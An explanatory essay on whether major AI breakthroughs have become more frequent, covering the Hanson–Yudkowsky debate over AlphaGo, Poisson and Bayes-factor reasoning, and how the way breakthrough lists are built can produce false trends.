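# Whether the Rate of Major AI Breakthroughs Has Changed Over the Past Seventy Years

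## The question and the dispute it came from

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) consists of many small improvements and an occasional large advance. Researchers have used the name AI since 1956, and the large advances of those seventy years have come at irregular intervals. An advance counts as a breakthrough if it is large enough to pass a stated threshold, which the person counting must set before starting. The rate is the expected number of breakthroughs per year, and the actual number in a given year can differ from it considerably. When several breakthroughs come close together, the rate may have risen, or they may have clustered by chance while the rate stayed the same.

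One much-discussed case is AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that plays the board game Go. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. Earlier programs had only reached amateur strength, and according to DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, the win came a decade before experts thought it possible. AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with two neural networks, one to propose moves and one to estimate who would win. It trained first on thousands of games between human experts.

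Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, reported that the program started from random play, trained against itself for three days, and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. The computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote in *A big step for AI*, a commentary for *Nature*, that AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million training games and four specialised chips, compared with 30 million games and 48 chips for the earlier version. Singh also cautioned that AlphaGo Zero remained extremely limited in what it knew and could do, compared with people and even with other animals.

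### Yudkowsky, Hanson and AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had been arguing about how AI would develop for years before AlphaGo. MIRI collected their early exchanges in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" refers to a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson also expected rapid change once AI could replace most workers, but spread across many systems and firms, and he thought Yudkowsky overestimated the probability of the single-system scenario.

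Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program played better without any of it. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view, the need to acquire such knowledge was supposed to keep AI from gaining ability quickly. The program was also simpler than its predecessor, and one laboratory had pulled ahead without a market of other firms to supply the parts. He also pointed out that in two years Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against it, but he thought the event should surprise Hanson more than it had surprised him.

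Hanson first answered, in October 2017, that computer science had long produced simple, general tools with superhuman performance on particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a linear regression. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, and he had never claimed that no more would be found.

In 2018 Hanson recast the disagreement as one about lumpiness, the share of total progress that comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. Yudkowsky had written about architecture and speed; the term and its statistical framing are Hanson's. Hanson argued that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes vary in size, and that one large AI advance should not much change the estimate for AI. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

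Yudkowsky objected to this whole line of defence in a podcast with the writer Sam Harris. MIRI published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). As Yudkowsky described it, Hanson's position was that present systems are narrow and that things will change when they become general. Yudkowsky wanted to know what could change Hanson's mind short of the world ending, and whether anyone would find out the theory was wrong before then. He did not recall getting a reply.

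Hanson then said that, besides two large advances in a row, unusually uneven citation counts in recent machine-learning research would shift his view. In principle, this answers the charge that nothing could refute his view in time, but citations take years to build up, so they could give only a late warning of a sudden change.

The claim about seventy years dates from September 2019, when Hanson spoke to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In the interview, published as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he accepted that AlphaGo was a lump. He said it looked out of line with a picture in which every team makes equal progress at all times, but not with the lumpiness of the previous seventy years of computer innovation.

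Hanson's comparison was with computing, a much wider field than AI, so a jump that is ordinary for computing could still be exceptional for AI. His remark concerns the size of advances, not how often they come, and should not be taken as a finding about seventy years of AI breakthroughs. In support, he mentioned citation data and a historical series on the best locomotive of each period, where the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total gain. Neither he nor Yudkowsky offered a dated list of AI breakthroughs.

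### Three things that "faster" can mean

People who say that AI is moving faster may mean that breakthroughs come more often, that breakthroughs are larger, or that steady progress between them is faster. Each would look different in the data.

If breakthroughs come more often, a list of dates with a fixed threshold for inclusion will show more entries per year and shorter gaps between them, even if the advances are no bigger than before. If breakthroughs are larger, the gaps can stay the same while the distribution of sizes, from many small advances to a few very large ones, shifts. To detect this, an analyst needs a measure of size for every entry as well as its date. If steady progress is quicker, a graph of some performance score over time will climb more steeply, but there may be no new events to list.

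Evidence for one of these claims can also look like evidence for another. Suppose that doubling the size required for an advance to count as a breakthrough always halves the number that qualify, a common pattern for things that vary widely in size. If every advance became twice as large, twice as many would pass the old threshold, and the resulting list would look exactly like one from a field where breakthroughs had become twice as frequent. Faster steady progress can have a similar effect. If the list consists of dates on which programs first beat people at various tasks, faster progress will shorten the intervals between them, even without any sudden jumps.

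Go illustrates all of this. DeepMind published Elo ratings, which measure relative playing strength, for its own programs and an older rival, Crazy Stone. Crazy Stone was rated about 1,900, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about 3,100, the version that beat Lee about 3,700, a later version named Master about 4,800, and AlphaGo Zero over 5,000. Someone compiling a list of dates has to decide whether this is one breakthrough or several, and Hanson's "two in a row" depends on that decision. Someone interested in size will notice the 1,200-point gap between Crazy Stone and the first AlphaGo. Fitting a line from October 2015 to October 2017 gives a climb of nearly 1,000 points a year.

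### How chance bunches events

The usual starting point for a list of dates is the Poisson process, a model in which events occur independently of each other at a constant rate. If the rate is λ events per year, the probability of exactly k events in t years is

P(k) = (λt)^k × e^(−λt) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). Take one breakthrough every five years, so that λ is 0.2 and a decade brings two on average. The chance that a decade brings none is e^(−2), or about 14%. The chance that it brings four or more is also about 14%. A decade with nothing in it and a decade with twice the usual number are therefore both unremarkable, and someone who lived through one after the other could easily believe that the field had changed.

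A longer record will contain more such stretches. Over seven decades at this constant rate, the chance that at least one decade has four or more breakthroughs is about 66%, and the chance that at least one has none is about 64%. The gaps between breakthroughs average five years, but 18% are shorter than one year and 14% are longer than ten.

The best-known demonstration that people misread this kind of bunching comes from wartime London, where many believed that German flying bombs were landing in clusters. In *An Application of the Poisson Distribution*, the actuary R. D. Clarke (1946) divided 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counted how many of the 537 hits fell in each. Real clustering would have produced more empty squares, and more squares with many hits, than chance would. For random scatter, the Poisson formula gave 227 empty squares and about nine with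 four or more hits. Clarke found 229 and eight. Random scatter would produce a worse fit than this 88% of the time. In *Observations Fitting the Poisson Distribution*, a passage from his probability textbook, Feller used the bombs to show that an untrained eye sees randomness as a tendency to cluster.

Feller also noted that counts of wrong telephone connections usually fit the Poisson model, but not when the events depend on each other, as with calls on party lines. AI advances do depend on each other to some extent. For example, AlphaGo Zero grew out of AlphaGo. The constant-rate Poisson process is therefore best treated as the simplest description of "no change" and used as a baseline for more complicated ones.

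### Null hypothesis, Bayes factor and power

The table gives the probability of each number of breakthroughs in a decade, both if the rate is still one every five years and if it has doubled.

| Breakthroughs in a decade | Rate unchanged (one every 5 years) | Rate doubled (one every 2.5 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 19.5% |
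| 5 or more | 5.3% | 37.1% |

The null hypothesis is that the rate has not changed, the case shown in the middle column. An analyst tests it by calculating how often a result at least as extreme as the observed one would occur if the hypothesis were true. Four or more breakthroughs would occur in 14% of decades, which is above the customary 5% cut-off, so a decade with four would not lead the analyst to reject the null hypothesis.

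A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The probability of exactly four breakthroughs is 19.5% if the rate has doubled and 9.0% if it has not, so the Bayes factor is about 2.2 in favour of doubling, which is weak evidence. Someone who began with a 50% probability of doubling should now raise it to 68%, and someone who began with 10% should raise it to 19%. A decade with no breakthroughs would be more informative, because it is 7.4 times more probable if the rate has not changed than if it has doubled.

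A test's power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. Suppose the analyst announces a rise whenever a decade brings five or more breakthroughs. If the rate has stayed the same, the analyst will wrongly announce a rise about 5% of the time. If the rate has doubled, the analyst will detect the rise only 37% of the time. With events this rare, a test that finds no change is only weak evidence that the rate stayed the same.

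### Why it matters for forecasts

Lumpiness affects how much warning people can expect, as Hanson illustrated in the AI Impacts interview. Suppose human-level AI is on average two centuries away. If it comes as a single lump that could fall in any year, the chance is one in 200 each year, and he granted that half a percent is high enough to justify doing something now. If it needs a great many small steps, it will take roughly two centuries, give or take perhaps 10%, and the chance of it arriving next year is close to nil.

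This again follows from the Poisson process. When progress requires n steps, each arriving at random, the spread of the total waiting time is about 1/√n of its average. A single step with an average wait of 200 years has a spread of 200 years. A hundred steps that average two years each have the same average total but a spread of only 20 years, which is Hanson's 10%. With a hundred steps, observers could also count those already taken and see roughly how far along they were.

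A higher rate also shortens the warning before the next breakthrough. If breakthroughs come once every five years on average, the chance of another within twelve months is 18%, however long ago the last one came. At double that rate, the chance is 33%.

The dispute also affects whether anyone can extrapolate from the past. Hanson did so when he estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, based partly on researchers' estimates of how far their own fields had come. Such a forecast fails if the pace it is based on has since changed. But discarding the older record makes any estimate of the rate less precise. At one breakthrough every five years, seventy years would provide about 14 events, enough to estimate the rate to within about 27% either way (one standard error). If an analyst suspected a recent change and used only the last decade, and that decade had four events, the error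 would be about 50%. Pooling all seventy years is better if the rate has held, but if it has changed, the pooled estimate won't describe the current rate, despite its smaller standard error.

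## Deciding what counts as a breakthrough and building the list

An analyst must decide which events count as breakthroughs before testing a list of their dates, and that choice can produce a trend by itself. The four main options are to count jumps in a performance measure, rely on experts or citations, count events that arrived well ahead of dated forecasts, or list problems and count those that AI solves.

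### Jumps measured in years of progress

A discontinuity is a jump in a performance measure, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress that it equals. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, looked for such jumps in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the steps. A researcher chooses a measure, collects the record values over time, and decides what the trend was just before each new record. The size of the jump is then

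(new record − old record) / earlier yearly rate − years since the old record

A jump of more than ten years counts as substantial, and one of more than a hundred years counts as large. A researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from a well-established trend, and called those that did robust.

Superconductors make a good worked example. These are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and the measure is the highest temperature at which any known material does so. Mercury, the first one found, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin in 1911. By 1986 the record was 35 kelvin, a gain of 0.41 kelvin a year. The next year a ceramic reached 93 kelvin. The jump that AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* reports follows directly:

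(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

The starting point matters little here. If the trend begins with the 1941 record of 16 kelvin, the rate is 0.42 kelvin a year and the jump equals 136 years of progress at that rate.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 substantial jumps, of which 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. The ten include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor, and none is in AI. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they treat their result as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

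Two of the case studies were about AI. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no ten-year jump in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. It did find a four-year jump in 2008, due partly to faster computers in the tests. The other case study was about AlexNet, the neural network that mislabelled 16.4% of images in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Every entrant in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%, and many histories date the rise of deep learning from AlexNet's result. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the improvement at three years of progress on the raw error rate, four on its logarithm and six on its reciprocal. Two years of earlier results are too few to show which scale is right, but AlexNet falls short of the ten-year threshold on all three.

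The assumed shape of the trend can matter even more. AI Impacts found 11 substantial jumps in the tonnage of Royal Navy warships when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it assumed hyperbolic growth, which steepens faster than exponential growth.

The method's main advantage is that other researchers can check the arithmetic. But it needs a long series of measurements, and many AI milestones have no earlier measurements because they are the first time a program did something at all. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) sets such cases aside because any first step from zero would count as infinitely many years of earlier progress.

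A more serious problem for judging whether breakthroughs have become more frequent is that a jump of a given size counts for less when steady progress is faster. After 1987 the superconductor record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. At that rate, another gain of 58 kelvin within a year would put the record only nine years ahead of trend, which is too few to count. If steady progress in AI has also sped up, the number of breakthroughs on the list could fall even though the field is moving faster.

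### Experts, citations, forecasts and fixed lists

Experts and historians can cover all seventy years and include advances that nobody measured, but they may disagree, and they judge with hindsight. A citation threshold is easier to reproduce, but the number of papers that pass it depends on the size of the field. Bamini Jayabalasingham's *A brief historical overview of artificial intelligence research* reports that AI publications grew 12.9% a year over five years, compared with 2.3% for research as a whole. At 12.9% a year, the number of AI papers doubles in under six years. If each paper cites about as many others as before, the total number of citations doubles too, so a fixed threshold of 1,000 citations becomes easier to pass.

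Adjusting for the growth of the field is difficult because the selection rule can determine the trend. Selecting the ten most-cited papers from each year guarantees a constant rate, while selecting a fixed share of all papers makes the count rise whenever the literature grows. *DeepDiveAI* (2024) identified 4.4 million AI papers from 1956 to 2023, with especially steep growth from 2010. Taking the top one in 100,000 from each year would give 44 papers, mostly recent ones, regardless of how the rate of real breakthroughs had changed.

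An analyst could measure how surprising an achievement was by comparing its date with forecasts. If the median forecast was 2030 and it happened in 2020, it came ten years early. An analyst could also count the achievements that forecasters had given less than, say, a 5% chance of happening as early as they did. The forecasts must have been made before the event, because people who know the outcome tend to think they expected it.

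The number of surprises depends on what forecasters expected as well as on how fast AI progressed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after their deadline, so by their forecast it was not a breakthrough. Such optimism keeps early events off the list. Later forecasters may raise their expectations after being surprised, so the same pace of progress would produce fewer surprises. The early decades also have too few specific, dated forecasts to support a seventy-year count.

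A fixed list of problems is written before the period in which solutions count, so nobody can add an entry later because it became famous. But the list leaves out whatever its writers did not foresee. A list from 1960 would probably have included chess, but not generating photographs from a written description.

A fixed list also has fewer problems left to solve as time passes. Suppose it starts with 20 problems, and each open problem has a 5% chance of being solved in any year. The first year brings one solution on average. After ten years about 12 problems remain, and the average has dropped to 0.6 a year, even though each remaining problem is as likely to be solved as before. The analyst should therefore divide the number of solutions each year by the number of problems still open. This corrected rate will still fall if the easier problems are solved first.

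### What existing lists contain

The research group Epoch AI keeps the most detailed dataset. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) described the original version, which had 123 milestone systems. By June 2026 the database had 3,545 models, and Epoch AI marks some of them as notable. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires every model to learn and to have been trained. A model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, a record on a recognised benchmark or a high training cost. Staff can also select models for their historical significance or at their own discretion.

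Some of these criteria can hardly apply to early work. No program of the 1960s had a million monthly users. To meet the cost criterion, a model must have cost at least $1 million to train, or 1% of the training cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher.

Coverage differs even more. Epoch AI listed 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from 2010 onward, or about four a year from 1950 to 2009 and about 200 a year since, a rise of more than fiftyfold. But it found the older models mainly in textbooks and reviews, without searching systematically, while it tracks new releases through news coverage, laboratory announcements and benchmarks. Much of the rise is surely real, since far more people now build models, but we can't tell how much from these counts.

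Our World in Data's *Annual number of AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2025) covers only notable systems and shows which years have any. If entries followed a Poisson process with a rate of λ per year, the expected share of empty years would be e^(−λ), so the observed share gives a rough estimate of λ.

| Period | Years with at least one notable system | Implied rate per year |
|---|---|---|
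| 1950s | 6 of 10 | 0.9 |
| 1960s | 7 of 10 | 1.2 |
| 1970s | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |
| 1980s | 9 of 10 | 2.3 |
| 1990s | 10 of 10 | no estimate possible |
| 2000s | 10 of 10 | no estimate possible |
| 2010s | 10 of 10 | no estimate possible |
| 2020–2025 | 6 of 6 | no estimate possible |

Taken at face value, the counts imply that the rate fell by four-fifths in the 1970s and then rose tenfold. Epoch AI counts only systems that learn, which may explain part of this pattern. Much of the AI of the 1970s and 1980s consisted of expert systems, programs that followed rules written by human specialists. According to *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning* (2023), expert systems were the subject of 17% of machine-learning publications at their peak in the 1990s. Epoch AI's rule excludes them, but almost everything the field produces now meets it.

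A timeline from AIRIC, a centre at the Politecnico di Milano, resembles a historian's short list and has no such requirement. It has four entries in the 1950s, one in the 1960s and none in the 1970s. Two of the 1950s entries, Turing's proposed test of machine intelligence and the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name, are not systems. The other two are the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program. The next entries are the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and the expert system XCON in 1980. Of these four programs, only Samuel's learned, so Epoch AI's rule would exclude the other three. Both lists have few or no entries from the 1970s, but the gap in AIRIC's means little because the list is so short. Adding one expert system from the decade, such as the medical program MYCIN, would have filled it.

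Public timelines can be even less strict about what they include. Globaïa's *Artificial Intelligence Timeline* lists 529 events and states no rule for including them. It starts with tic-tac-toe in 1300 BC and labels both Boolean algebra and Talos, a bronze giant from Greek myth, as "notable". Counting events by decade from such a list would mostly reflect what its compilers found interesting.

Benchmarks are the simplest example of how a selection rule can create a trend. Suppose programs set a new record on each benchmark every two years. A rule that admits every record would add ten entries a year to the list if there were 20 benchmarks and 100 if there were 200, even though progress on each benchmark would be no faster. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) covered 2,298 benchmark datasets in papers from 2000 to 2020, most of them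 from the second decade. Epoch AI limits the problem by requiring a benchmark to be well cited, widely used or the subject of a reputable publication, but the number of benchmarks that qualify can still grow.

The threshold also affects the count within a single year. Zoya Malik's *70 Years of AI* counted 944 models from 2024 in Epoch AI's data, more than from 1950 to 2018 combined. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted 58 notable models from the United States, China and Europe in the same year. Malik also trained a classifier to predict which models Epoch AI had marked as notable. The best predictor was the year of publication, which Malik attributed mainly to how the dataset had expanded.

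### How a constant rate can look like a rising one

Suppose that one breakthrough has come every five years throughout, with seven in the first 35 years and seven in the next 35. If people have forgotten half of the early ones, a list will have three or four from the first period and seven from the second. The rate will appear to have doubled. In general,

apparent rise = true rise × (share of later events listed / share of early events listed)

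If the true rate is constant and the list includes 90% of the later breakthroughs but only 30% of the earlier ones, the rate will appear to have tripled.

A longer list does not correct for missing early breakthroughs. If each period had 100 real breakthroughs and the list missed half of the early ones, it would contain 50 early entries and 100 later ones. If each entry were equally likely to come from either period, a split at least this skewed toward the later period would occur less than once in 30,000 tries. A statistical test would therefore give very strong evidence that the rate had changed, even though it had not.

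Early results that led nowhere also disappear from the textbooks, while an equally striking result from last year stays on the list because nobody yet knows whether it will lead anywhere. Citation thresholds have the opposite effect, since recent papers have had little time to collect citations. Under its earlier rules, Epoch AI dealt with this by selecting models from 2020 onward subjectively, so any change in the count at 2020 might come from the switch in method. Its citation threshold has also risen, from 1,000 in the *Epoch Database Guide* to 5,000 in the current documentation, although its introduction to the dataset still gives 1,000.

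People's standards also shift as once-impressive abilities become ordinary, and the net effect on the list could go either way. Many people used to regard chess as a sign of general intelligence, but someone compiling a list today may think of a chess program as ordinary software and leave out early game-playing programs. Early breakthroughs would then seem rarer than they were. People who see new models every month may also overlook an advance that would have astonished them in 1990, which would hide a real rise in the rate of breakthroughs.

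Publicity favours recent events more consistently, because the field has grown and more people now announce and report its results. It also favours single events over gradual progress. Deep Blue's win received huge coverage, while the ratings of chess programs on standard hardware rose fairly steadily for decades.

### Building a better list

The first step is to write down the threshold for a breakthrough before looking for events. For example, an event could count if a program matched skilled people, in a documented test, at a task that no earlier program had done at that level. The rule should also state whether programs that do not learn, theory, and hardware can count, and whether events are dated by the result or its publication.

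Raters should then score the candidates without knowing the dates, using short descriptions that give the best earlier performance and the new one but leave out names and years. Raters will sometimes still guess the period, since a checkers program suggests the 1950s and a chatbot suggests the 2020s. Several raters of different ages would help, and their disagreements would show how much the list depends on who made it.

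An analyst who scores each advance's size as well as its date can try several thresholds. In the invented example below, each half of the record actually had 32 advances. List-makers remember all 32 from the later half. From the earlier half, they remember a quarter of those between size 1 and 2, half of those between 2 and 4, three-quarters of those between 4 and 8, and all of the larger ones.

| Minimum size | True number in each half | Listed from early half | Listed from later half | Apparent rise |
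|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 15 | 32 | 2.1 times |
| 2 | 16 | 11 | 16 | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 1.1 times |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | none |

If breakthroughs of every size had really become twice as common, every row would show about a twofold rise. A rise that shrinks as the threshold goes up suggests that smaller breakthroughs from earlier years have been forgotten. But the largest breakthroughs are few, so chance can easily hide or produce this pattern.

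We can also compare two independent lists to estimate how many events are missing from both. Suppose one has ten early breakthroughs, another has eight, and four appear on both. The second list includes four of the first list's ten, or 40%. If its eight entries are also 40% of all early breakthroughs, the total is about 20. The two lists together have 14, so about six are missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. Famous events tend to appear on every list, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Copying between lists has the same effect, and Globaïa names Epoch AI, Our World in Data and Wikipedia among its sources.

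The analyst could compare old and recent events more fairly by judging each on the evidence available five years after it. A program from 1959 would be judged on what people had written by 1964, and one from 2016 on what they had written by 2021. In December 2026 such a list would have to stop at December 2021, before ChatGPT, which is a serious drawback if the suspected change is recent. The analyst can keep a provisional list for the years since, but should not combine it with the older entries, because it has not passed the same test.

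Finally, the rule has to cover how to count related systems. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, applied AlphaGo Zero's approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. A University of Miami poster on the history of AI has separate entries for AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI prefers the version of a model that used the most computing power, and includes other versions if they are notable themselves. AI Impacts noted that AlphaZero might be a discontinuity in playing several games with one system, but questioned whether anyone had worked on that before.

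Whether the three programs count as one breakthrough or three can decide the result of a test for a change in the rate. They span 26 months, from AlphaGo's first win over a professional to AlphaZero. At an average of one breakthrough every five years, the chance of at least one in 26 months is 35%, and the chance of three or more is 1%. The programs therefore look like strong evidence that the rate had risen if they are counted separately, but not if they are counted as one event.

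One workable rule is to merge later versions by the same team within three years into the first entry, unless a later version passes the written threshold when compared with the one before it. If the threshold is matching skilled people at a task, AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are probably one event, because AlphaGo had already beaten a top professional at Go before AlphaGo Zero, and a chess program had beaten the world champion long before AlphaZero. If the threshold includes new methods, AlphaGo Zero could be a second event because it learned without human games. One event is the safer count for a test that assumes events are independent, because the later programs built on the first. The analyst can then repeat the test with three events to see whether the conclusion changes.

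## What one very large advance can show

AlphaGo's advance is easier to measure than most because Go programs had ratings long before it appeared. It was three to five years ahead of the trend in those ratings, well short of the decade that most accounts give. Even if AlphaGo counts as a breakthrough, one breakthrough is very weak evidence that they have become more frequent.

### How far AlphaGo jumped

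For *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) ran a tournament between AlphaGo and the strongest earlier programs, with about five seconds per move. Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games. On their Elo scale, a 230-point lead means a 79% chance of winning and equals roughly one dan, the unit used to grade strong amateur Go players. They also tested AlphaGo with different numbers of general-purpose processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks much faster.

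| Program | Processors | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 1,888 | none |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 | – |
| AlphaGo without neural networks | 48 CPUs | 1,457 | none |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 | 1.1 |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 2,738 | 3.5 |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo on many machines | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 | 5.3 |

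The versions with one and two GPUs played at two seconds a move, so their leads over Crazy Stone are approximate.

The last column assumes that programs had been gaining one dan, or 230 points, a year. That pace comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, in which Katja Grace compiled several records of Go programs up to 2013. They mostly showed gains of about one dan a year. One dan corresponds to one handicap stone, a free move that the stronger player gives the weaker one at the start. The Crazy Stone in the tournament was a 2015 version, so less than a year had passed since the old record. The full AlphaGo was therefore a jump equal to about five years of progress at the earlier pace, and the single-machine version a jump equal to about four.

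By this arithmetic AlphaGo would miss the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses and rank close to the 2008 jump in chess. Go programs had made sudden gains before, too. Grace describes the Ing challenge, a series of prize matches against strong young players that ended in 2000. In one year the handicap that the best program needed fell from 17 stones to 13, while in another three years it did not fall at all. (The prizes went down in steps of two stones, which makes the record look jumpier than the programs were.)

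Another scale gives a smaller jump. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, counts a professional grade as a third of a stone, which makes a top professional three stones stronger than an amateur 6 dan. Crazy Stone and Zen had both reached 6 dan on KGS, an online Go server. Improving by a stone a year, they would have needed about three years to catch up with Lee Sedol. The true gap may be larger, because AlphaGo beat Lee comfortably and the strength of a 6 dan varies a good deal between rating systems.

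### What forecasters expected

The "decade" comes from experts' remarks, including one in *Wired* by Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar figure for when a program would beat the world champion, by extending the trend of programs improving by one dan a year.

Others expected superhuman Go sooner. Miles Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, recalled that Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in 2011 and predicted it in four years, which was one year off. In 2015 Michael Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage it would take five years at most. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts on the subject. He thought AlphaGo had perhaps come a few years ahead of schedule, which agrees with the ratings.

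Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reports that before the Fan Hui result, forecasters on Metaculus gave a Go program a 30% chance of beating a professional, and that afterward they gave it 90%. That is a big revision, but 30% is already much higher than anyone confident that the win was ten years away would have estimated.

The forecasts for the match against Lee are less useful. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) attracted 571 forecasters and closed at 98% for AlphaGo, but only on 12 March, three days after play began. Before the match, one forecaster there had put the chance of Lee winning all five games at 65% to 75%.

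### Better method or more resources

Brundage thought that resources explained much of AlphaGo's lead. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most of its rivals. According to computer-go.info, an event in November 2014 still used laptops with two processor cores. With a single GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. Brundage also pointed out that other programs were improving quickly as they adopted neural networks. A Facebook program written by one or two people had gained two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016.

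The ratings support part of this argument. Grace found that doubling a Go program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, with diminishing returns. Going from Crazy Stone's 32 CPUs to AlphaGo's 1,202 is about five doublings, which would account for about 500 points of AlphaGo's 1,211-point lead. AlphaGo itself gained only 250 points when it moved from one machine to the full cluster, which had 25 times the CPUs and 22 times the GPUs.

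The single-GPU version is a poor guide to what AlphaGo could do on modest hardware, because adding one more GPU raised its rating by 557 points. Without neural networks, the program rated about 470 points below Crazy Stone despite having more CPUs, so the new method clearly mattered a great deal. But the networks needed GPUs to run fast enough, and Crazy Stone used none, so the ratings can't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the hardware. They also can't show how far two people would have got with the same ideas.

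Resources are a weaker explanation for the next advance, AlphaGo Zero. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated it 1,446 Elo points above the version that beat Lee, although AlphaGo Zero played on far fewer specialised chips. At 230 points a year, that gain would have taken more than six years, but it took about a year and a half. Master, the version that beat top professionals online in January 2017, was already 1,119 points above the version that beat Lee. Master used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games.

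The chip comparison for this second jump covers only playing, not training, and this version of AlphaGo Zero had trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. The program's rating is also so far above any human's that converting Elo points into dan, and dan into years, is questionable.

### What one event does to the odds

Suppose that events as large as AlphaGo normally come four times in seventy years, or 0.286 times in five years on average. The rival hypothesis is that the rate tripled five years ago, which raises the average for those five years to 0.857. If k events have happened since then, the Bayes factor in favour of tripling is the ratio of the two Poisson probabilities:

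[0.857^k × e^(−0.857)] / [0.286^k × e^(−0.286)] = 3^k × e^(−2 × 0.286)

Each event multiplies the factor by three. The exponential term is about 0.56 and counts against tripling, because stretches without an event are less likely at a higher rate. The last column of the table shows the probability that someone should assign to the rate having tripled if they started at 10%.

| Events in five years | Probability if rate unchanged | Probability if rate tripled | Bayes factor | Updated probability of tripling |
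|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 42% | 0.56 | 6% |
| 1 | 21% | 36% | 1.7 | 16% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 16% | 5.1 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 15 | 63% |

One event is weak evidence for an increase of any size, not just a tripling. For a rate r times as high, the factor after one event is r × e^(−(r − 1) × 0.286), which peaks at 1.7 when r is 3.5. For a tenfold rise, the factor is about 0.8, because five years at that rate would probably have brought more than one event.

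Under this formula, two large advances in a row are stronger evidence than one, as Hanson remarked, since the second raises the factor from 1.7 to 5. But the formula assumes that the advances are independent. If a team that has made one such advance has a fixed chance of making another soon afterwards, whatever the rate in the field as a whole, then the second advance is no evidence about that rate, and the factor stays at 1.7. Master and AlphaGo Zero, which came from the team behind AlphaGo, fit this description.

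### Choosing the window after the event

These factors also assume that the analyst settled on the last five years beforehand. In practice a striking event usually prompts the question, and it is tempting to start the window just before it. Suppose one event happened within the past year and none in the nineteen years before that. The Bayes factor for a tripled rate then depends heavily on when the tripling supposedly began:

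| Supposed start of the higher rate | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 1 year ago | 2.7 |
| 5 years ago | 1.7 |
| 10 years ago | 0.96 |
| 20 years ago | 0.31 |

An analyst with no reason to prefer one date should average over all of them. With equal weight on each whole number of years from one to twenty, the average factor is 1.1, which is almost no evidence. Picking the most favourable date more than doubles the factor.

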